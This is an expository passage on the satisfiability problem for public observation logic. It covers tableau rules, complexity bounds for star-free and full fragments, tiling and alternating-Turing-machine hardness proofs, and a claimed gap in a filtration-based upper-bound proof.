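For a formula $\varphi$, the tableau starts with $(\sigma\ \varepsilon\ \varphi)$, $(\sigma\ \varepsilon\ \checkmark)$ and a link from $\sigma$ to itself for each agent. Rules then add further terms. A formula with "or", or an operator $\langle\pi+\pi'\rangle$, splits the tableau into two branches, one for each alternative. The other main rules are as follows:

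| If a branch contains | then add |
|---|---|
| $(\sigma\ w\ \hat{K}_i\psi)$ | a new world $\sigma'$ with $(\sigma,\sigma')_i$, $(\sigma'\ w\ \checkmark)$ and $(\sigma'\ w\ \psi)$ |
| $(\sigma\ w\ K_i\psi)$, $(\sigma,\sigma')_i$ and $(\sigma'\ w\ \checkmark)$ | $(\sigma'\ w\ \psi)$ |
| $(\sigma\ w\ \langle a\rangle\psi)$ | $(\sigma\ wa\ \checkmark)$ and $(\sigma\ wa\ \psi)$ |
| $(\sigma\ w\ [\pi]\psi)$ and $(\sigma\ wa\ \checkmark)$ | $(\sigma\ wa\ [\pi\backslash a]\psi)$ |
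| $(\sigma\ w\ [\varepsilon]\psi)$ | $(\sigma\ w\ \psi)$ |
| $(\sigma\ wa\ \checkmark)$ | $(\sigma\ w\ \checkmark)$ |
| $(\sigma\ w\ p)$ or $(\sigma\ w\ \neg p)$ | the same fact with $\varepsilon$ in place of $w$ |

The rule for $\langle a\rangle$ forces a world to survive $a$. The rule for $[\pi]$ applies only after another rule has marked the world as surviving a letter, and it then replaces $\pi$ with its residual.

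A branch closes if it contains both $p$ and $\neg p$ for the same world and word. If every branch closes, $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable. For example, let $\varphi$ be the conjunction of $\hat{K}_i\langle a\rangle p$ and $\langle a\rangle K_i\neg p$, which contradicts the no-miracles principle. The tableau then has only one branch:

| Step | New terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(\sigma\ \varepsilon\ \varphi)$, $(\sigma\ \varepsilon\ \checkmark)$, $(\sigma,\sigma)_i$ | start |
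| 2 | $(\sigma\ \varepsilon\ \hat{K}_i\langle a\rangle p)$, $(\sigma\ \varepsilon\ \langle a\rangle K_i\neg p)$ | "and" in step 1 |
| 3 | $(\sigma'\ \varepsilon\ \langle a\rangle p)$, $(\sigma'\ \varepsilon\ \checkmark)$, $(\sigma,\sigma')_i$ | $\hat{K}_i$ in step 2 |
| 4 | $(\sigma'\ a\ p)$, $(\sigma'\ a\ \checkmark)$ | $\langle a\rangle$ in step 3 |
| 5 | $(\sigma\ a\ K_i\neg p)$, $(\sigma\ a\ \checkmark)$ | $\langle a\rangle$ in step 2 |
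| 6 | $(\sigma'\ a\ \neg p)$ | $K_i$ in step 5, since $\sigma'$ survives $a$ |
| 7 | closed | steps 4 and 6 |

If the second half is instead $[a]K_i\neg p$, no rule marks $\sigma$ as surviving $a$, so the rule for $[a]$ never applies and the branch stays open. An open branch to which no more rules apply describes a model. The words marked with $\checkmark$ give each world its expression, so $\sigma$ expects $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma'$ expects $a$. The proposition $p$ is true at $\sigma'$. At $\sigma$, the first half of the formula is true because of $\sigma'$, and the second half is vacuously true because $a$ cannot occur there.

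The printed rules need three small additions. The rule for $[\varepsilon]$ should apply to $[\pi]$ whenever $L(\pi)$ contains the empty word. Otherwise, a branch stays open for the unsatisfiable formula $[a+\varepsilon]p\wedge\neg p$. There should also be a rule for $\langle\varepsilon\rangle$ that adds the formula following it, and a rule for $\langle\emptyset\rangle$ that closes the branch.

### What the restricted languages cost

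The tableau for a star-free formula is always finite. Without repetition, no relevant word is longer than the formula, so each world has at most exponentially many words to track. Only the operators $\hat{K}_i$ create new worlds, and chains of new worlds need be no longer than a polynomial in the length of the formula. A nondeterministic algorithm can therefore guess an open branch of exponential size and check it in exponential time, so satisfiability for star-free formulas is in NEXPTIME.

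A world may need a different successor for each of exponentially many words, rather than only polynomially many successors as stated in the proof. The tree is still of exponential size, because this exponential branching occurs over only polynomially many levels.

Chakraborty and colleagues obtained these results:

| Formulas | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Word | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
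| Star-free | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME-complete |

The complexity results for the word fragment come from PAL, through the translation with propositions $q_w$. They are the same as for propositional logic (one agent) and epistemic logic (several agents), so observing particular words does not raise the complexity. Choice between words does raise it. With one agent, epistemic logic is only NP-complete, but a star-free formula can alternate between "some observation" and "every observation" and so express quantified Boolean formulas, as in model checking.

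**Tiling a square.** Chakraborty and colleagues use a tiling problem to show that the star-free problem is NEXPTIME-hard with several agents. The task is to decide whether tiles of given types, with coloured edges, can fill a $2^n$ by $2^n$ square so that touching edges match in colour and a given tile $t_0$ is in the corner. This problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The square has $4^n$ cells, but the formula that describes it may be only polynomially long in $n$.

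Naming a cell takes just $2n$ bits, $n$ for its column and $n$ for its row, so $2n$ propositions are enough. Comparing neighbouring tiles is harder, because a formula about the facts at one world can't refer to the tile at another. The proof therefore uses two copies of the tiling, $A$ and $B$. Each world stands for a pair of cells, one from each copy, and records the tile on both. Propositions can then express all the conditions on pairs:

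- If the $A$-cell is the corner, its tile is $t_0$.
- If the two cells have the same position, they have the same tile.
- If they are neighbours, their tiles match along the shared edge.

(The printed formulas leave out the second condition. In the third, they compare columns without requiring the same row, and rows without requiring the same column.)

The two copies create a new problem. Many worlds share an $A$-cell and differ in their $B$-cells, and they must all agree about the $A$-tile. Observations make it possible to say so. The letters $A$ and $\bar{A}$ stand for the bits 1 and 0, and each world allows only the word of $2n$ such letters that spells its own $A$-cell. Observing a word therefore deletes every world with a different $A$-cell. The formula

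$$[(A+\bar{A})^{2n}]\bigvee_t \Box^{4n} q^A_t$$

says that, whichever cell the word picks out, all the remaining worlds have the same tile $t$ on it. A similar formula with $B$ and $\bar{B}$ covers the other copy.

The operator $\Box$ combines the knowledge operators of two agents. The agents' links form a binary tree in which each level fixes one more of the $4n$ bits, and $\Box$ moves down one level. The pairs of cells are the leaves of this tree.

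**The problem is NEXPTIME-hard even with one agent.** Chakraborty and colleagues could prove only PSPACE-hardness for this case. They hoped to reach NEXPTIME by relating the logic to S5 × K, whose models are products of an epistemic model and a model for a second operator. Changing the tiling argument is enough to prove the result, because observations can replace the tree.

Let $r$ be true at the starting world and false at the others, and let agent $i$ confuse all of them. The starting world allows every word that spells a pair of cells, while each other world allows only the words that spell its own. Then

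$$[(A+\bar{A})^{2n}\cdot(B+\bar{B})^{2n}]\hat{K}_i\neg r$$

forces the model to contain a world for every pair. The rest of the conditions need no tree either. For instance, the requirement that worlds agree about the $A$-tile becomes

$$[(A+\bar{A})^{2n}]\bigvee_t K_i(\neg r\rightarrow q^A_t).$$

All these formulas are star-free and polynomially long, so satisfiability for the star-free fragment is NEXPTIME-complete even with one agent. No published paper seems to have stated this.

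### Why repetition makes the search harder

With repetition, an observation operator can cover infinitely many words, so the tableau may never finish. In August 2025, Ghosh and colleagues presented a proof that satisfiability for full POL is 2EXPTIME-complete. The proof of the lower bound needs only a small repair, but the proof of the upper bound has a gap because it covers only models with a limited number of worlds.

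The proof first limits the number of worlds. The set $FL(\varphi)$ contains the formulas that matter for the truth of $\varphi$: the parts of $\varphi$, their negations, and the results of unpacking observation operators, such as $\langle\pi\rangle\langle\pi^*\rangle\psi$ from $\langle\pi^*\rangle\psi$. Its size is proportional to the length of $\varphi$. Given a model of $\varphi$, the proof merges all worlds that satisfy the same formulas in $FL(\varphi)$ and gives each merged world the expression of any one of its members. This method, called filtration, leaves at most $2^{|FL(\varphi)|}$ worlds.

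In many modal logics, such a limit is enough for decidability, because a computer can try every model up to that size. This doesn't work in POL, because a world's expression may be arbitrarily long. Even with one world and one letter, there are infinitely many possible expressions ($a$, $aa$, $aaa$ and so on).

### Bubbles in place of expressions

Ghosh and colleagues therefore remove the expressions. In their proof, a bubble is a set of worlds with links for each agent and a set of formulas from $FL(\varphi)$ at each world. These formulas include statements about the future. For example, if the set at a world contains $\langle a\rangle\top$, then $a$ can occur there.

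A bubble transition structure connects bubbles by arrows with letters on them, at most one arrow per letter from each bubble. It must meet these conditions:

- Some world in the initial bubble carries $\varphi$.
- If a world carries $\langle a\rangle\psi$, it is still there after $a$, and it then carries $\psi$.
- Worlds that survive keep their facts and their links.
- If a world carries $\langle\pi\rangle\psi$, some path of arrows spells a word in $L(\pi)$ and leads to a bubble where the same world carries $\psi$.

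The last condition prevents a structure from postponing $\psi$ for ever by repeating a loop.

Their example is the formula

$$[a]\bot \wedge \hat{K}_i(\chi\wedge[a^*]\chi),$$

where $\chi$ is short for $\langle a\rangle(p\vee q)$.

Two bubbles are enough. The first contains world $s$, where $a$ cannot occur, and world $t$, where it can occur any number of times. The letter $a$ leads to a second bubble that contains only $t$, and from there back to the same bubble. To recover the expression of a world, treat the structure as a finite automaton that accepts a word if the world is still there after it. This gives $\varepsilon$ for $s$ and $a^*$ for $t$. (The paper gives $aa^*$ for $t$, which has the same prefix set and so works equally well.)

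There are only finitely many possible bubbles for a given formula. Ghosh's thesis used a similar structure to get an upper bound of doubly exponential memory. The 2025 proof improves this to doubly exponential time by translating the problem into deterministic propositional dynamic logic (DPDL), a logic of programs in which each action leads from a state to at most one next state.

A state in DPDL has facts but no agents, so the translation has to describe a whole epistemic model by propositions. It gives the worlds labels $\ell$ and uses three kinds of proposition:

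- $@\ell.\psi$ means that $\psi$ is true at world $\ell$.
- $R_i(\ell,\ell')$ means that agent $i$ cannot tell $\ell$ from $\ell'$.
- $\textit{surv}(\ell)$ means that $\ell$ has survived so far.

The truth conditions of POL then become formulas that must hold at every state, such as

$$
\begin{aligned}
@\ell.\hat{K}_i\psi &\leftrightarrow \bigvee_{\ell'}\big(R_i(\ell,\ell')\wedge\textit{surv}(\ell')\wedge @\ell'.\psi\big), \\
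@\ell.\langle\pi\rangle\psi &\leftrightarrow \langle\pi\rangle\big(@\ell.\psi\wedge\textit{surv}(\ell)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Other formulas keep the facts and links constant and prevent dead worlds from returning. The translation is exponentially long because there are exponentially many labels. Deciding satisfiability in DPDL takes time exponential in the formula's length, so the whole procedure takes doubly exponential time.

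### A formula that needs infinitely many worlds

The gap is in the first step, because filtration can make a true formula false. Imagine someone listening to knocks ($a$) that never stop, who thinks after each one that it may have been the last:

$$[a^*](\langle a\rangle\top \wedge \hat{K}_i[a]\bot).$$

This is true at a world $s$ whose expression is $a^*$ if the listener cannot tell $s$ from any of the worlds $t_0, t_1, t_2, \ldots$, where exactly $n$ knocks are expected at $t_n$. After $k$ knocks, $t_k$ is the world where no more will come.

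No finite model can satisfy the formula. After any number of knocks, there must be a remaining world that the next knock will delete. The listener therefore needs a different world for each knock, and a finite model eventually runs out of them.

Filtration leaves only three worlds here. It keeps $s$ and $t_0$ separate but merges $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ into one, because they satisfy the same formulas in $FL(\varphi)$. Whichever expression the merged world gets, the formula is false after at most two knocks. The mistake is in a lemma that merged worlds can make a formula $\langle\pi\rangle\psi$ true with the same word. In the case for repetition, the proof assumes that $FL(\varphi)$ contains the infinitely many formulas $\langle a\rangle\psi$, $\langle a\rangle\langle a\rangle\psi, \ldots$, but $FL(\varphi)$ is finite.

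The rest of the argument establishes that a computer can decide in doubly exponential time whether a formula is true in some model with at most $2^{|FL(\varphi)|}$ worlds. For models of any size, full POL has not been proved decidable, and neither has EPL, which depends on it. The knocking formula doesn't show that either logic is undecidable. The version that Ghosh and colleagues published in November 2025 contains the same theorem, and no correction seems to have appeared since.

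For a single agent, a repair looks feasible. One could replace the limit on the number of worlds with a record, updated after each observation, of which sets of formulas from $FL(\varphi)$ the surviving worlds satisfy, without counting how many worlds satisfy each set. In the knocking example, this record never changes, although worlds keep disappearing. With several agents, the record would also have to include which kinds of world each agent cannot tell apart, which kinds the other agents cannot tell apart from those, and so on, so it might grow exponentially with each level of nested knowledge.

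### Three copies of a Turing machine

The proof of the lower bound uses alternating Turing machines. Such a machine may have two possible next steps. It accepts from an existential configuration if at least one of them leads to acceptance, and from a universal configuration if both do. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that alternating machines with exponential memory can solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. Ghosh and colleagues translate any such machine and its input into a POL formula that is satisfiable exactly when the machine accepts.

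The letters $a$ and $b$ represent the two possible steps, and worlds represent the cells of the tape. The contents of a cell change during the computation but facts in POL do not, so propositions can record only a cell's position. Its contents have to be encoded in the observations expected at its world, where a special letter for the symbol $\alpha$ can occur next when the cell contains $\alpha$.

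After a step, the contents of a cell depend on what that cell and its two neighbours contained before. Suppose the machine is in state $q$, reads 0, writes 1, moves right and enters state $q'$. Writing the state next to the symbol under the machine's head, the step changes the tape as follows:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | $q0$ | 2 | 1 |
| After | 3 | 1 | $q'2$ | 1 |

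The new contents of cell 3 depend on $q0$, 2 and 1. Two copies of the tape, as in the tiling proof, would encode only two of these symbols at one world, so this proof superposes three. Each world represents three positions, one in each copy, and separate letters encode the symbols there. At worlds where the three positions are consecutive, a formula can refer to all three symbols and specify what the middle one becomes after $a$ and after $b$.

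Further formulas keep the copies equal. As in the tiling proof, letters that spell a position delete all worlds with a different position, and the remaining worlds must agree on the symbol. The printed formulas don't require the starting world to survive these letters, so the agreement condition could be true just because that world was deleted. The 2023 tiling proof includes a corresponding requirement, and adding it here repairs the argument.

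Finally, a letter *win* marks success. It can occur in every accepting configuration and in no rejecting one. In a non-final existential configuration, it can occur if it can occur after $a$ or after $b$, and in a non-final universal configuration, it can occur if it can occur after each of them. The whole formula requires that *win* can occur at the start.

This proof uses two agents to build a binary tree of positions. But the change that let the tiling proof use one agent also works here, so full POL is 2EXPTIME-hard even with a single agent.

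The construction also shows that considering only finite models wouldn't close the gap in the upper bound. A machine with exponential memory can count to $2^{2^n}$ before it stops. If we add another agent $k$ who, before every step, must consider it possible that neither $a$ nor $b$ can occur, then each step deletes a world, as in the knocking example. The resulting formula has a finite model, but any such model has at least $2^{2^n}$ worlds, which is more than filtration allows when $n$ is large.

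### Repeated announcements

POL allows unlimited repetition. Joseph Miller and Lawrence Moss proved in 2005 that adding unlimited repetition to PAL makes it undecidable, but their proof relies on announcements about knowledge.

Whether a world survives such an announcement depends on which other worlds are left, as with each silence in the muddy children puzzle. Each round can therefore affect worlds one link further away, and with unlimited repetition a formula can describe effects over any distance. In POL, however, whether an observation deletes a world depends only on that world's own expression.

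Ghosh and colleagues also note that arbitrary PAL, which is undecidable, becomes decidable if announcements can't contain knowledge operators. Both comparisons are encouraging because POL lacks the known source of undecidability, but neither proves that full POL is decidable.

### The cost of temporal alternatives

Ghosh's thesis examines whether satisfiability is much easier to decide for some part of linear temporal logic (LTL) with knowledge than for the full logic. When agents share a clock and have perfect recall, satisfiability for the full logic is decidable but non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials $2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot^{n}}}}$ of fixed height bounds the time needed. It becomes undecidable if formulas can also refer to common knowledge.

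| Logic | Satisfiability with several agents |
|---|---|
| Epistemic logic, PAL | PSPACE-complete |
| DEL with action models and a choice of events | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Star-free POL | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Full POL, at most $2^{\lvert FL(\varphi)\rvert}$ worlds | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Full POL, any number of worlds | 2EXPTIME-hard, no proved upper bound |
| LTL with knowledge, shared clock and perfect recall | non-elementary |
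| CTL with knowledge | undecidable |
| PAL with repeated announcements | undecidable |

For models of limited size, deciding whether a formula can be true takes far less computation in POL than in LTL with knowledge, even though POL can express conditions that LTL cannot, such as "after an even number of observations". Whether this advantage extends to all models depends on the missing upper bound. If the record of surviving worlds grows exponentially with each level of nested knowledge, the two logics could require similar amounts of computation.

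This problem is harder for computation tree logic (CTL) with knowledge than for POL, because an agent may confuse points on different branches of time. Agents in POL can't, so one can treat each epistemic model in the unfolded structure separately from those on other branches.
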